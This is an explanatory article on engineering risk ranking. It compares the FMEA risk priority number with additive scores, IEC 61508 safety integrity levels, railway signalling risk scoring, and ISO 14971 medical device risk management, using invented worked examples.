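Outside the car industry, the general standard for FMEA is IEC 60812, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes for all kinds of products and processes. Its 2018 edition made the RPN optional, although some accounts say the standard abolished it. That edition also introduced a variant that adds the ratings instead of multiplying them. For safety-related electronics, IEC has a separate standard, IEC 61508, which uses failure rates (the expected number of failures per unit of time) instead of the ratings used in an ordinary FMEA.

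### The RPN in two editions of IEC 60812

The second edition of IEC's *Analysis techniques for system reliability* (2006) covered the ranking of failure modes in its main text and gave tables for rating severity, occurrence and detection. An annex contained RPN calculations for a piece of car electronics. The foreword listed "the methods used widely in the automotive industry" among the additions since the 1985 first edition, so the RPN probably came from the carmakers' manuals. A later clause covered the limitations and deficiencies of FMEA as a whole.

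The third edition of IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018) describes the RPN in an informative annex, which offers explanation but sets no requirements. A company can therefore follow the standard without calculating an RPN. The same annex contains the other ranking methods, including a criticality matrix (a risk matrix for failure modes), so they are equally optional. According to the introduction, a team may rank failure modes by severity alone or combine severity with other measures.

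The most likely reason is that IEC wanted one text for every industry. The first change listed in the foreword is that the main text is now generic, and the examples in the annexes include paint spraying, a blood sugar calculator and the ordering of medicines from a pharmacy. The list contains no objection to the RPN. Its additions include "alternative means of calculating risk priority numbers" and a method based on a criticality matrix, although the 2006 edition already had such a matrix. Another annex presents an FMECA of a power supply in two forms, one with RPNs and one with a matrix that leaves out detection. The 2018 definitions use the word "deprecated" for "fault mode", an older name for a failure mode, and not for the RPN.

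The 2018 edition also lets companies draw up their own rating tables, whereas the 2006 edition proposed ten levels for each rating, according to *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019). The paper cites the 2018 standard, along with twelve papers, for a list of the RPN's faults that includes gaps, ties and sensitivity to small changes. IEC therefore seems to acknowledge at least some of these faults while keeping the RPN.

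The 2018 edition was still current in the spring of 2026. IEC was selling it in May, and Electrosuisse's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), which covers the work of the Swiss national committee, lists no newer edition among the publications of 2025. A revision may be coming. In November 2025, IEC TC 56 (2025), the committee responsible for the standard, listed it among the documents its techniques group was working on, but gave no stage or date. The committee's list two years earlier did not include it (IEC TC 56, 2023). The group was then short of active members and wanted to finish its existing work first.

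### Adding the ratings

The standard's name for the additive variant is the alternative RPN. Ciani and colleagues trace it to papers that Braband published in 2003 and, with Griebel, in 2004. It is meant for logarithmic scales, on which each step up multiplies the underlying quantity by a fixed factor, the base b. Multiplying the three quantities then means adding the three ratings:

b^S × b^O × b^D = b^(S + O + D)

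The two faults that tied at an RPN of 240 make a good test. In the earlier illustration of expected cost, each fault arose in one unit in 20. Inspection missed one in a hundred units with the lethal fault and every unit with the nuisance fault, and the failures cost $10 million and $50. Suppose that a team rates them on scales with a base of 10, rounding to the nearest level:

- Severity runs from 1 for a cost of $10 to 7 for a cost of $10 million.
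- Occurrence runs from 1 for one unit in a million to 7 for every unit.
- Detection runs from 1 for an inspection that misses one faulty unit in a hundred to 3 for one that misses them all.

| Fault | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | 7 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 42 |
| Nuisance | 2 | 6 | 3 | 11 | 36 |

The sums differ by 3, so the lethal fault carries about 1,000 (10³) times the risk. The expected costs differed by a factor of 2,000, and rounding accounts for the discrepancy. Multiplying the same ratings gives 42 and 36, which makes the two faults look nearly equal.

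Addition works here because the scales are logarithmic. Adding the original ratings, (10, 8, 3) and (3, 8, 10), gives 21 both times, so the lethal failure and the nuisance would still tie. That tie would be correct if the original scales were logarithmic with a base of 10, but only because the ratings would then mean that the lethal failure does ten million times as much harm and that inspection misses one ten-millionth as large a share of the faulty units.

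With a base of 10 and ten levels, the lowest detection rating would stand for a test that misses one faulty unit in a billion, and no real inspection is that good. Severity can easily use seven or eight tenfold levels, but detection has room for only three or four. A company that wants to add its ratings therefore needs scales of different lengths, or else different bases and a weight for each rating. For example, if a step in severity means a factor of 10 and a step in occurrence means a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10), a point of occurrence should count half as much as a point of severity.

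Rounding also limits the method. Each rating can be off by half a step, so with a base of 10 the sum of three ratings can misstate the risk by a factor of about 32 in either direction. Two failure modes with the same sum can therefore differ in risk by a factor of nearly 1,000. A smaller base reduces the error but requires the experts to make finer distinctions. They still have to put injuries and annoyance on one scale, as they do when they estimate expected cost.

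The safety levels in ISO 26262, the car safety standard, can also be reasonably derived by adding the class numbers for severity, exposure and controllability. This works because the classes are logarithmic, according to Krisper. Railway signalling engineers also add scores.

### A comparison on a train's air conditioning

At the University of Florence, Ciani and colleagues compared the RPN with the additive version and three other formulas. They first counted how many different values each formula produces from the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings, and how many combinations can share a value:

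| Formula | Different values | Most combinations with the same value |
|---|---|---|
| S × O × D (the ordinary RPN) | 120 | 24 |
| S + O + D | 28 | 75 |
| 3^S + 3^O + 3^D | 220 | 6 |
| O × D × e^S | 420 | 4 |
| log (S × O × D) | 120 | 24 |

The sum takes every whole number from 3 to 30, so it has no gaps, but it has many more ties than the RPN. The two exponential formulas have few ties, but their maximum values are hundreds or thousands of times that of the RPN. The last formula takes the logarithm of the RPN, which compresses the scale but never changes the order. This is different from using ratings that are already logarithmic.

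The paper then applies the formulas to ten failure modes of the compressor, blower and air flow detector in a railway carriage's air-conditioning system. Three reliability experts supplied the ratings and based occurrence on the manufacturer's failure rates. Every formula ranked an electrical failure of the blower first, but the rankings below it differed. Three failure modes with different ratings all had a sum of 21, and one failure mode moved from fourth place by RPN to second under the formula 3^S + 3^O + 3^D. The paper concludes that the ordinary RPN gives the most reasonable order.

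This is weak evidence for the RPN. The comparison used no independent record, such as repair costs or breakdowns, to show which order was right. The paper counts ties against the sum, but on logarithmic scales failures of similar risk should tie. It also notes that the standard intends the alternative RPN for scales on which each step stands for a constant factor, but it does not establish that its own scales met that condition. The comparison was therefore not a fair test of the additive method. The agreement about the blower is more informative, because it means that the choice of formula did not change which failure ranked worst.

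In a second round, Ciani and colleagues used ratings from 1 to 5. The failure modes ranked seventh and tenth swapped places, two others tied, and the rest of the order stayed the same. They recommend five levels or fewer for occurrence because the failure rates of the parts in one system usually span only a few powers of ten. That is a sensible reason for a coarse scale, but a team that has the failure rates may not need to convert them into ratings at all.

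### Safety integrity levels in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. An example is a unit that shuts a boiler's fuel valve when the pressure gets too high. IEC published the first edition between 1998 and 2000 and the second in 2010. Each safety function has a target called a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands of required reliability:

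| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column is for functions that have to act once a year or less, like the shut-off unit. The last column is for functions that act more often or all the time.

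Severity matters when the company sets the target. Suppose the pressure would get too high once in ten years and the company will accept an explosion at most once in 20,000 years. The shut-off unit may then fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the function needs SIL 3. The standard also permits qualitative methods for choosing the target, and its guidance includes a risk matrix with six categories of likelihood and four of consequence. Expert judgment and the weaknesses that Cox found in risk matrices can therefore affect the target, even when every later step is a calculation.

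### FMEDA and diagnostic coverage

Engineers check a design against its target with a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). The general FMEA standard, IEC 60812, includes an example in its annexes for an electronic circuit in a safety control system. An FMEDA starts with the same list of failure modes as any FMEA, but adds a failure rate for each mode. The engineers sort the modes into safe ones, which shut the equipment down, and dangerous ones, which would stop the safety function from working. They then work out what share of each failure rate the system's automatic self-tests detect. For dangerous failures, this share is called the diagnostic coverage.

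Here is an invented FMEDA for the shut-off unit, with rates in failures per billion hours:

| Failure mode | Failure rate | Effect | Diagnostic coverage | Dangerous and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output stage switches off | 300 | Safe | not needed | 0 |
| Power supply fails | 200 | Safe | not needed | 0 |
| Processor freezes | 300 | Dangerous | 95% | 15 |
| Output transistor sticks on | 100 | Dangerous | 90% | 10 |
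| Pressure reading drifts low | 100 | Dangerous | 75% | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | Half dangerous | 90% overall | 50 |

The total is one failure in a million hours. Half of the failures are dangerous, and the self-tests miss a tenth of those:

10⁻⁶ × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ undetected dangerous failures per hour

The table also shows that the drifting pressure reading causes only a tenth of all failures but half of the undetected dangerous ones, so adding a second sensor for comparison would help more than using a better processor.

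Diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that self-tests detect, takes the place of the detection rating. Raising it from 90% to 99% divides the rate of undetected dangerous failures by ten, because the tests miss 1% of dangerous failures instead of 10%. A better detection rating also lowers the RPN, but the size of the reduction is not tied to how much detection improved.

Self-tests by definition never find the remaining failures, so somebody has to test the whole unit from time to time. Suppose that a technician does this once a year and finds every fault. A fault can arise at any point in the year, so it stays hidden for half a year on average. For small failure rates, the average probability that the unit is out of action when the boiler needs it is the undetected rate multiplied by half the time between tests. A year has 8,760 hours:

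5 × 10⁻⁸ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁴

This is in the SIL 3 band. Dangerous failures that the self-tests detect add very little to the probability if the unit then shuts the boiler down or is repaired quickly. Testing every five years instead of every year would raise the probability to 1.1 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band. The band applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve, so a chain of five such parts with yearly tests would also have a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻³.

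The calculated probability is only one of three conditions for a SIL. The second concerns redundancy. In the example, 95% of all failures are either safe or detected. Under one of the two routes the standard allows, that share permits only SIL 2 for a single unit with a microprocessor, and SIL 3 would require a second unit as a backup. The third condition is systematic capability, a grade for how well the development process prevents design errors. The part with the lowest grade limits the whole function. A supplier who advertises a "SIL 3" component based only on its failure rate has not shown that it meets the other two conditions.

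### Disputed failure rates

An FMEDA can be no more accurate than its failure rates, which often aren't strictly measured. For electronic parts, engineers commonly take a rate from a handbook and adjust it for temperature, voltage and other stresses. The handbooks use different data and models, so they can give different rates for the same part. IEC is still working on the problem. Electrosuisse lists a new IEC technical report on the failure rates of electric components among the publications of 2025, and IEC TC 56 is developing a global method for predicting the reliability of electronic components.

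Manufacturers can also calculate failure rates from units that customers return. But customers throw some failed units away, and the manufacturer may not know how many hours the others ran. Measuring a very low rate directly also takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that a unit has no more than 5 × 10⁻⁸ undetected dangerous failures per hour, a manufacturer needs about 60 million operating hours without such a failure, such as 1,000 units running for nearly seven years. Somebody also has to test the units well enough to find failures that the self-tests miss.

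Diagnostic coverage is also open to dispute. Engineers can measure it by introducing faults into a circuit and counting how many the self-tests catch. They can also take a value from the standard, which grades diagnostic techniques as low, medium or high, with coverage of up to 60%, 90% or 99%. These grades are based on expert opinion, which makes them similar to a detection rating. In the example, claiming 99% instead of 90% would move the unit from the SIL 3 band to the SIL 4 band without any change to the circuit. A supplier just short of a higher band is tempted to overstate coverage, just as a supplier whose RPN is slightly above a customer's threshold is tempted to lower a rating.

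An outsider can test a claim about coverage. A coverage of 99% means that 99 out of 100 dangerous failures trigger an alarm, weighted by how often each occurs. A test can show that a detection rating of 4 should have been a 5 only if the scale defines its levels as measurable shares. The SIL bands also leave room for error in the estimated failure rate, which in the example could be more than four times as high before the unit dropped out of the SIL 3 band.

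Redundant systems also require an estimate of the share of failures that have a common cause, such as a lightning strike or a technician's mistake that disables two units at once. If two shut-off units failed independently, the average probability of finding both out of action would be about 6 × 10⁻⁸. But if only 5% of the undetected dangerous failures have a common cause, they alone contribute 5% of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than 150 times the figure for independent failures. An informative annex of IEC 61508 provides a scored checklist for estimating this share.

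### Software

Software does not have a failure rate in the sense that a transistor does. Transistors of the same type fail at different times, so engineers can count the failures and divide by the operating hours. A programming error is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right inputs occur. Running a thousand copies for a year on ordinary inputs reveals little about an error that only an unusual combination of inputs triggers, and a backup unit running the same program does not protect against that error.

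For this reason, IEC 61508 sets out methods for specifying, writing and testing new software instead of requiring a failure rate for it. These methods become stricter as the SIL rises. At the highest level, for example, the standard strongly recommends tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. No calculation connects these methods to the probabilities in the SIL table, so the claim that a program is good enough for SIL 3 depends on agreement among experts about good practice, even when the figures for the circuit board it runs on have two significant digits.

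## Railway signalling: scores tied to accident rates

Railway signalling engineers also use SILs, but they often lack the data to calculate how reliable a safety function must be. German engineers kept quick scoring for this purpose and set conditions that a scoring method must meet. The ordinary RPN fails several of them. Their replacement method adds points, and each point represents a fixed change in the permitted failure rate of a piece of equipment.

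### The same number for different risks

Jens Braband, a safety specialist at Siemens, proposed the additive RPN. In *Rapid Risk Assessment of Technical Systems in Railway Automation*, Braband (2012) objects that ordinary RPN schemes can give the same number to risks that differ by orders of magnitude, and different numbers to similar risks.

Three invented failure modes illustrate both complaints. In this example, each step on each scale multiplies the underlying quantity by √10, or about 3.2, so two steps multiply it by ten.

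| Ratings | RPN | Sum of ratings | Risk compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 64 | 12 | 1 |
| 8, 8, 1 | 64 | 17 | about 316 |
| 8, 2, 2 | 32 | 12 | 1 |

The failure modes with an RPN of 64 differ in risk by a factor of about 300. The failure mode with an RPN of 32 carries exactly the same risk as the one rated 4 on every scale.

On a car supplier's worksheet, an error like this ranks a failure in the wrong place. In signalling, the score determines how reliable the equipment must be, so an error by a factor of 300 shifts that requirement by more than two safety integrity levels (SILs).

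Braband doesn't consider an ordinary risk matrix good enough either. Its designers have to calibrate it for each application, and its result depends on whether the team applies it to a whole system or to one part. Users can also confuse the frequency of a hazard, such as a signal that wrongly shows green, with the frequency of the accident that may follow. A matrix also doesn't account for barriers, meaning anything that can still prevent the accident, such as a driver who sees the other train and brakes.

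### The European target of one failure in a billion hours

To calibrate a scoring method, its designers need a risk level that the authorities accept. The EU's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 352/2009* (2009) provides one. If the failure of a technical system could lead directly to a catastrophe, the risk needs no further reduction once the failure rate is at or below 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. Civil aviation has a similar criterion.

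At this rate, a set of points (the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another) would fail dangerously about once in 114,000 years. A network with 10,000 sets would still have one such failure about every 11 years.

The 2009 criterion covered only catastrophes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) turned it into a pair of design targets:

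| Type of accident | Typical consequences | Maximum failure rate per operating hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many people affected, several deaths | 10⁻⁹ |
| Critical | Very few people affected, at least one death | 10⁻⁷ |

The targets apply to electrical, electronic and programmable systems but not to purely mechanical ones. A member state normally can't demand stricter targets before it recognises a system approved elsewhere in the EU, although it can do so through a notified national rule to preserve its existing level of safety. A company may use a less demanding target if the failure doesn't lead directly to an accident and the company can show that barriers provide the same level of safety.

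European law allows a company to estimate risk quantitatively or qualitatively. The company can skip the estimate if it follows a recognised code of practice or compares its system with a similar one that has proved safe in use. If it does make an estimate, both regulations say that minor changes in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different requirements. The ordinary RPN is sensitive to small changes in the ratings, which makes this condition hard to meet.

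### Requirements for a scoring method

In 2011, the German standards institute DIN and the German association of electrical engineers VDE published DIN V VDE V 0831-101, a pre-standard for scoring methods in signalling. Braband lists 28 requirements in this first edition, 22 on constructing a method and six on using it.

Calibration against an accepted level of risk, such as the 10⁻⁹ criterion, matters most for comparison with the RPN. A calibrated score corresponds to a definite failure rate, but an RPN doesn't, so a customer who sets an RPN threshold of 100 can't say how much risk it allows.

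The pre-standard also requires scores to be proportional to risk, which the RPNs of 64, 64 and 32 for the three failure modes are not. Small changes in the input must lead to small changes in the output, as in the European regulations. Designers of the method must err on the side of caution, write a user guide and allow for barriers that may fail together. Users must justify their ratings and keep a record of the hazards.

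No particular method is compulsory. According to the contents list in VDE (2011), the first edition described two methods in informative annexes. One was a risk graph for urban transit, a branching diagram used to determine a SIL by answering a few questions about a hazard. The other was Braband's Risk Score Matrix.

The current edition is VDE's *Electric signalling systems for railways* (2022), which is still a pre-standard. VDE says that no regional or international standard has the same scope. The Risk Score Matrix now has its own document, part 103 of the series, which DIN's *Elektrische Bahn-Signalanlagen* describes as the user guide that part 101 requires. According to VDE (2020), part 103 also derives example requirements for common signalling functions and contains a proof that the matrix satisfies part 101. In 2021 the matrix was still the only scoring method that anyone had designed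 and validated against part 101's requirements.

### The Risk Score Matrix

An analyst starts with a function of the signalling system, such as locking a set of points, and asks what happens if it fails. The answer should be a typical bad accident, worse than average but not the worst imaginable. The analyst then assigns it to one of five severity categories, A to E. The categories are defined by fatalities and weighted injuries, where a serious injury counts as roughly a tenth of a death and a light one as roughly a hundredth.

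Category E, for accidents with several deaths, has a permitted failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which matches the European criterion. Category D, for a single death or several serious injuries, has 10⁻⁸. The typical accident is equivalent to five deaths in category E and one in category D, so the matrix tolerates about half as much expected harm from the larger accidents:

Category E: 5 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.000000005 deaths per hour

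Category D: 1 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.00000001 deaths per hour

Braband calls this a slight risk aversion. The figure for category D was also ten times stricter than the target for critical accidents that the European Commission set three years later. The matrix is coarse at the top of the scale, since an accident with three deaths and one with a hundred are both in category E.

These rates apply when nothing stands between the failure and the accident. If there are barriers, the analyst gives them points. A barrier can be a person who intervenes, an independent technical system, an operating condition or simply the fact that trains rarely need the function. For a person, the points come from three short tables:

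| Aspect | Points |
|---|---|
| Type of action | 4 for a well-practised skill, 2 for following a trained rule, 0 if there is no rule or routine |
| Working conditions | 1 if good, 0 if there is a problem such as noise, poor light or heat |
| Stress | 1 if the workload is about right, 0 if it is too high or too low |

Suppose that a failure could cause a category E accident, but a driver who follows a trained rule can still stop the train. The working conditions are good and the workload is reasonable, so the driver scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Each point relaxes the permitted failure rate by a factor of √10:

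10⁻⁹ × (√10)⁴ = 10⁻⁹ × 100 = 10⁻⁷ failures per hour

Two points are worth one SIL, so the four points lower the equipment requirement from SIL 4 to SIL 2. In effect, the method assumes that the driver prevents 99 out of 100 accidents. It allows this credit only for trained and experienced staff whose safety task doesn't conflict with another goal, such as performance. The railway also has to monitor in service whether the barrier works as well as the analyst assumed.

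A generous score for the driver allows cheaper equipment, but the score can be tested, as diagnostic coverage can. If drivers in a simulator missed the danger in one run out of ten, the score should be 2.

The credit in Braband's own examples is much smaller. In one, equipment that monitors the position of points could report it wrongly, so that a fast passenger train runs over points set in the wrong direction. The points may happen to lie the right way, and at low speed the staff may prevent an accident. Together these two possibilities count for one scoring point, which relaxes the target from 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁹.

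The other example is a level crossing that fails to protect road traffic. It starts in category D at 10⁻⁸ and also ends with one point, for a target of 3 × 10⁻⁸. The severity estimate already reflects the chance that road users will see the train in time. Braband also considers that high-speed lines have no level crossings and busy lines have few. The single point summarises all of this, so it still depends on an expert's judgment.

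### Barriers that fail together

Adding points for several barriers is correct only if they fail independently. If the train in the first example also had a separate warning system worth two points, these and the driver's four would total six, and the equipment would be allowed to fail at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. But if the driver relies on the warning to notice the danger, a broken warning system disables both barriers.

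Braband therefore reduces the score of each additional barrier according to how strongly it depends on the earlier ones. For the driver's four points, the reductions work out as follows:

| Dependence on the warning system | Driver's remaining points | Total points | Permitted failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Low | 3 | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Medium | 2 | 4 | 10⁻⁷ |
| High | 1 | 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
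| Complete | 0 | 2 | 10⁻⁸ |

A better driver would not help much, because even the maximum of six points falls to three with low dependence, two with medium and one with high. This reduction is realistic because a common cause limits what two barriers can achieve together, as it did for the pair of boiler shut-off units.

Under the rules for dependence between people, two tasks have low dependence rather than full independence even when the person, place and operating situation all differ. If two of these three are the same, the dependence is medium.

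Braband estimates that one day of training is enough for an analyst who already knows the system. When the tables don't suit a problem, the analyst can take the basic rate from the matrix and assess the barriers with a fault tree or an event tree. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that cause it. An event tree starts with an initiating event and follows what happens as each safeguard succeeds or fails.

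*Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems* (Jovicic, 2017), the EU railway agency's own guide to the design targets, uses these tools. One of its examples is a detector on a train that warns of overheated axle bearings. An FMEA identifies the hazards, and a fault tree then helps set the detector's safety requirements. FMEA is still used for its original purpose of finding failures, while a different method determines how often they may happen.

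The case for the Risk Score Matrix rests mostly on how it was built. Braband shows that its steps are consistent, that it agrees with the European criterion and that a higher risk always leads to a stricter requirement. The severity categories have some empirical support, because their developers checked them against the accident database of Germany's national railway, Deutsche Bahn. The points for human barriers come from simple, deliberately cautious screening methods for human error. Braband's paper includes no accident record for equipment that got its target from the matrix, and at one failure in a billion hours, such a record would take a very long time to collect.

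### An RPN for defects in service

German signalling standards also kept a measure called an RPN for defects discovered after equipment enters service. Braband, de Stefano and Stutzbach (2009), in *Risikoorientierte Beurteilung von potenziellen Sicherheitsmängeln*, explain that someone must decide quickly how long the railway can keep operating with the defect, because switching the equipment off means running trains under fallback procedures that are less safe than normal operation.

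Their method rates how often the defect would create a dangerous situation at a single installation. The scale runs from 0 for once in a million years to 17 for every day, in steps of about √10. Suppose that 500 sets of points have had a software fault for two years, and that it has moved the points under a train once. That is one event in 1,000 years for each set of points, which has a rating of 6. A table then gives the time allowed for repair:

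| Rating | SIL 2 function | SIL 3 function | SIL 4 function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 months | 36 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 60 months | 12 months | 1 month |
| 6 | 36 months | 4 months | Extra protection needed |
| 7 | 12 months | 1 month | Extra protection needed |

If controlling the points is a SIL 4 function, the railway has to reduce the risk before it can keep using them. A temporary speed limit with a score of 2 would lower the rating to 4 and allow four months for the repair. If the team can't work out the SIL, it must assume SIL 4.

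Braband and colleagues require the method to meet conditions much like those that part 101 later set for scoring. The result is called an RPN, but the method adds and subtracts points instead of multiplying ratings.

This method belongs to a different part of the same series, DIN VDE V 0831-100. The contents list from VDE (2019) shows the method in a normative annex, so it was part of the requirements. The pre-standard has since become a full standard, VDE's *Electric signalling systems for railways* (2023). VDE limits the standard to potential safety defects and states that it does not replace a safety analysis.

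### Trains without drivers

The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research commissioned the ATO-RISK project to work out what risks are acceptable when trains on the federal network run without a driver. The project chose the Risk Score Matrix for this much larger task because, according to its 2021 plan, a quantitative analysis would need many parameters that nobody in Germany could estimate reliably. Even with a few parameters, the combined uncertainty can exceed a factor of ten, which is too much to determine which SIL a function needs. The project aimed for results that were correct to an order of magnitude, which is about the precision the matrix offers.

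Scoring does not supply the missing data, so experts still have to estimate how severe an accident would be and how well the barriers work. But they choose from a limited set of options, follow instructions to err on the safe side, and get a result that looks no more precise than it is.

Automation also removes the driver as a barrier. In the earlier example, the four points credited to the driver allowed a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Without a driver, the same function has to meet 10⁻⁹ per hour unless something else provides those points. Some of the example requirements in part 103 also assume that staff act as a barrier, so the project planned to find these assumptions and turn each one into a requirement for the automatic system. The target failure rate is the same whether that system uses relays or artificial intelligence.

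High speeds were a further difficulty because German accident statistics contain few accidents on high-speed lines, and the categories in part 103 reflect regional and conventional long-distance trains. Above 160 km/h, the project would need a separate argument and perhaps a higher severity category.

### International standards and the reliability of trains

The international standard for railway safety also allows scoring. *Railway applications* (IEC 62278-2, 2025), which derives from the European standard EN 50126-2 of 2017, covers qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative approaches to estimating risk explicitly. An informative annex gives an example of rating a barrier in tables, according to the component's failures, how well engineers know it, and how the railway uses and maintains it. Another annex covers common calculation mistakes, such as confusing failure rates with probabilities.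 The standard sets no safety targets for particular applications.

The ordinary RPN is still used to study how reliably trains run. In *FMECA Assessment for Railway Safety-Critical Systems Investigating a New Risk Threshold Method* (2021), Catelani, Ciani and colleagues apply it to the heating and air conditioning of a high-speed train. They base the occurrence rating on failures per million kilometres, because a train works only part of the day. They had hardly any data on detection, so they reduced that scale to three levels, which also reduces its influence on the RPN. They aim to direct maintenance and design work to the worst components, and a rough ranking is often enough for that.

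Reliability and safety overlap here, though, because the same system has to provide emergency ventilation in a fire. Catelani and colleagues calculate a threshold between critical and negligible failure modes from the RPNs themselves, to avoid relying on expert opinion. That removes one subjective choice, but the ratings behind the RPNs remain subjective. The threshold is also not tied to an accepted accident rate, so a failure mode below it is less urgent than those above it but not necessarily safe enough.

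## Medical devices and medicines: what their risk management standards require

ISO 14971, the medical device standard, and ICH Q9, the international guideline for medicines, both define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Neither definition includes detection as a separate factor, so the RPN fits ISO 14971 badly, although the standard does not ban it by name. ICH Q9 still describes a form of FMEA that ranks failures by score. Its 2023 revision added advice on subjective scoring, and the official training slides warn companies not to rely too heavily on RPNs.

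### From hazard to harm

The current edition of ISO 14971 dates from 2019, and its companion guidance, ISO/TR 24971, from 2020. *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, by van Vroonhoven, who heads the working group responsible for both documents, explains the terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A sequence of events can turn a hazard into a hazardous situation, in which people, property or the environment are exposed to it. Harm is the injury or damage that may follow.

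Here are two invented examples:

| Step | Infusion pump | Radiotherapy machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A strong painkiller that slows breathing | Radiation |
| Sequence of events | A nurse enters ten times the intended rate | Staff give the prescribed treatment |
| Hazardous situation | The patient receives too much of the drug | Healthy skin receives some of the radiation |
| Harm | Brain injury from lack of oxygen | Red, sore skin |

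Neither machine failed, since the pump ran at the rate the nurse entered and the radiotherapy went exactly to plan. ISO 14971 covers both cases because it requires manufacturers to consider a device in normal condition as well as with a fault. An FMEA of the pump's parts would miss the nurse's mistake, though a separate FMEA of the steps in using the pump could catch it. The radiotherapy example contains no failure for any FMEA to list.

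Manufacturers can split the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Van Vroonhoven calls the split helpful but not mandatory. Suppose that a patient gets the overdose in one of every 1,000 uses of the pump, and that one in ten of these patients suffers a brain injury:

P = P1 × P2 = 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

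The same overdose might leave half of the patients drowsy for a few hours, so the probability of that harm would be 1 in 2,000. Manufacturers have to assess each kind of harm separately, because a milder harm can be common enough to carry the greater risk. An FMEA row typically pairs the worst effect with the frequency of the cause. For the pump, that would give brain injury a frequency of 1 in 1,000, ten times its true probability. The ordinary RPN doesn't correct this because it has no rating for P2.

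### Where detection belongs

Detection does matter in ISO 14971, through its effect on P1 or P2. The pump could compare each rate with the normal range for the drug and refuse anything outside it. If this check stops nine out of ten wrong entries, P1 falls to 1 in 10,000. A monitor could also sound an alarm when the patient's breathing slows. If staff then arrive in time to prevent nine out of ten brain injuries, P2 falls to 1 in 100. With both measures:

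P = 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

This assumes that the alarm works equally well for the errors that get past the check. Factory inspection also lowers P1, because fewer faulty pumps reach patients.

A team that uses RPNs can easily credit such a measure twice. The range check makes overdoses rarer, so the team lowers the occurrence rating. It also catches wrong entries, so the team lowers the detection rating. If both ratings fall from 4 to 2, the RPN drops to a quarter of its former value.

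ISO 14971 also ranks the ways of controlling a risk. A manufacturer should first try to make the design inherently safe, for example by making it impossible to touch high-voltage parts. Protective measures come next, and van Vroonhoven counts alarms among them. Warnings and instructions come last. The RPN doesn't rank controls this way, so a better alarm can lower it as much as a safer design can.

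### What FMEA can contribute

The guidance report has an annex on techniques that support risk analysis. A contents list from DIN shows six techniques there, including FMEA, fault trees and event trees. The annex is informative, and ISO (2020) notes that approaches outside the guidance can also satisfy the standard.

Manufacturers asked the British standards body BSI, whose assessors review their files, whether FMEA is still among the best ways to evaluate risk. BSI replied in its *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) that FMEA is a tool and "not itself risk management". FMEA works upwards from one fault at a time, so it may miss hazards that arise only when several parts fail together, and it does not consider normal use. BSI suggests adding a top-down method such as a fault tree. An effective FMEA also usually needs a list of components, but risk management is supposed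 to influence the design before that list is final.

BSI also confirms that manufacturers may use qualitative or quantitative methods, so a device maker can keep RPNs on its worksheets. But using them to decide which risks are acceptable can conflict with European law, which requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible. According to BSI, that means adding controls until another one would bring no further reduction or would worsen the balance between benefit and risk. A rule that nobody needs to act on an RPN below 100 is hard to reconcile with this duty. Van Vroonhoven accepts a risk matrix as an aid but stresses that the criteria for acceptable risk must also take regulations and other standards into account.

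The manufacturer must then weigh all the remaining risks together against the benefits of the device. Fifty risks of serious injury might each look acceptable at a probability of 1 in 100,000 per use, but together they add up to about 1 in 2,000. Probabilities of the same harm can be added in this way, but RPNs can't, because their sum has no meaning.

### Software faults and cyberattacks

When the probability of a risk cannot be estimated, ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to list the possible consequences and use them to decide what controls are necessary. In practice, the decision then depends mainly on severity. The contents list of ISO/TR 24971 has a heading for such risks, and also separates random faults, such as a component that wears out, from systematic ones, such as a programming error.

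A common cautious approach is to assume that the software will fail. Since its first edition in 2006, IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has required manufacturers to make this assumption when they classify software by how badly it could hurt someone. Later steps in the chain can still have estimated probabilities. Suppose that a programming error could make the pump run ten times too fast, and that a separate mechanical limiter fails to stop it one time in 1,000:

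P1 = 1 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000

P = 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

The probability of 1 means that the manufacturer does not count on the software being reliable, so the protection has to come from something else. It does not mean that the pump is expected to go wrong at every use. An occurrence rating of 2 for the same error would lower the RPN without any evidence that the error is rare.

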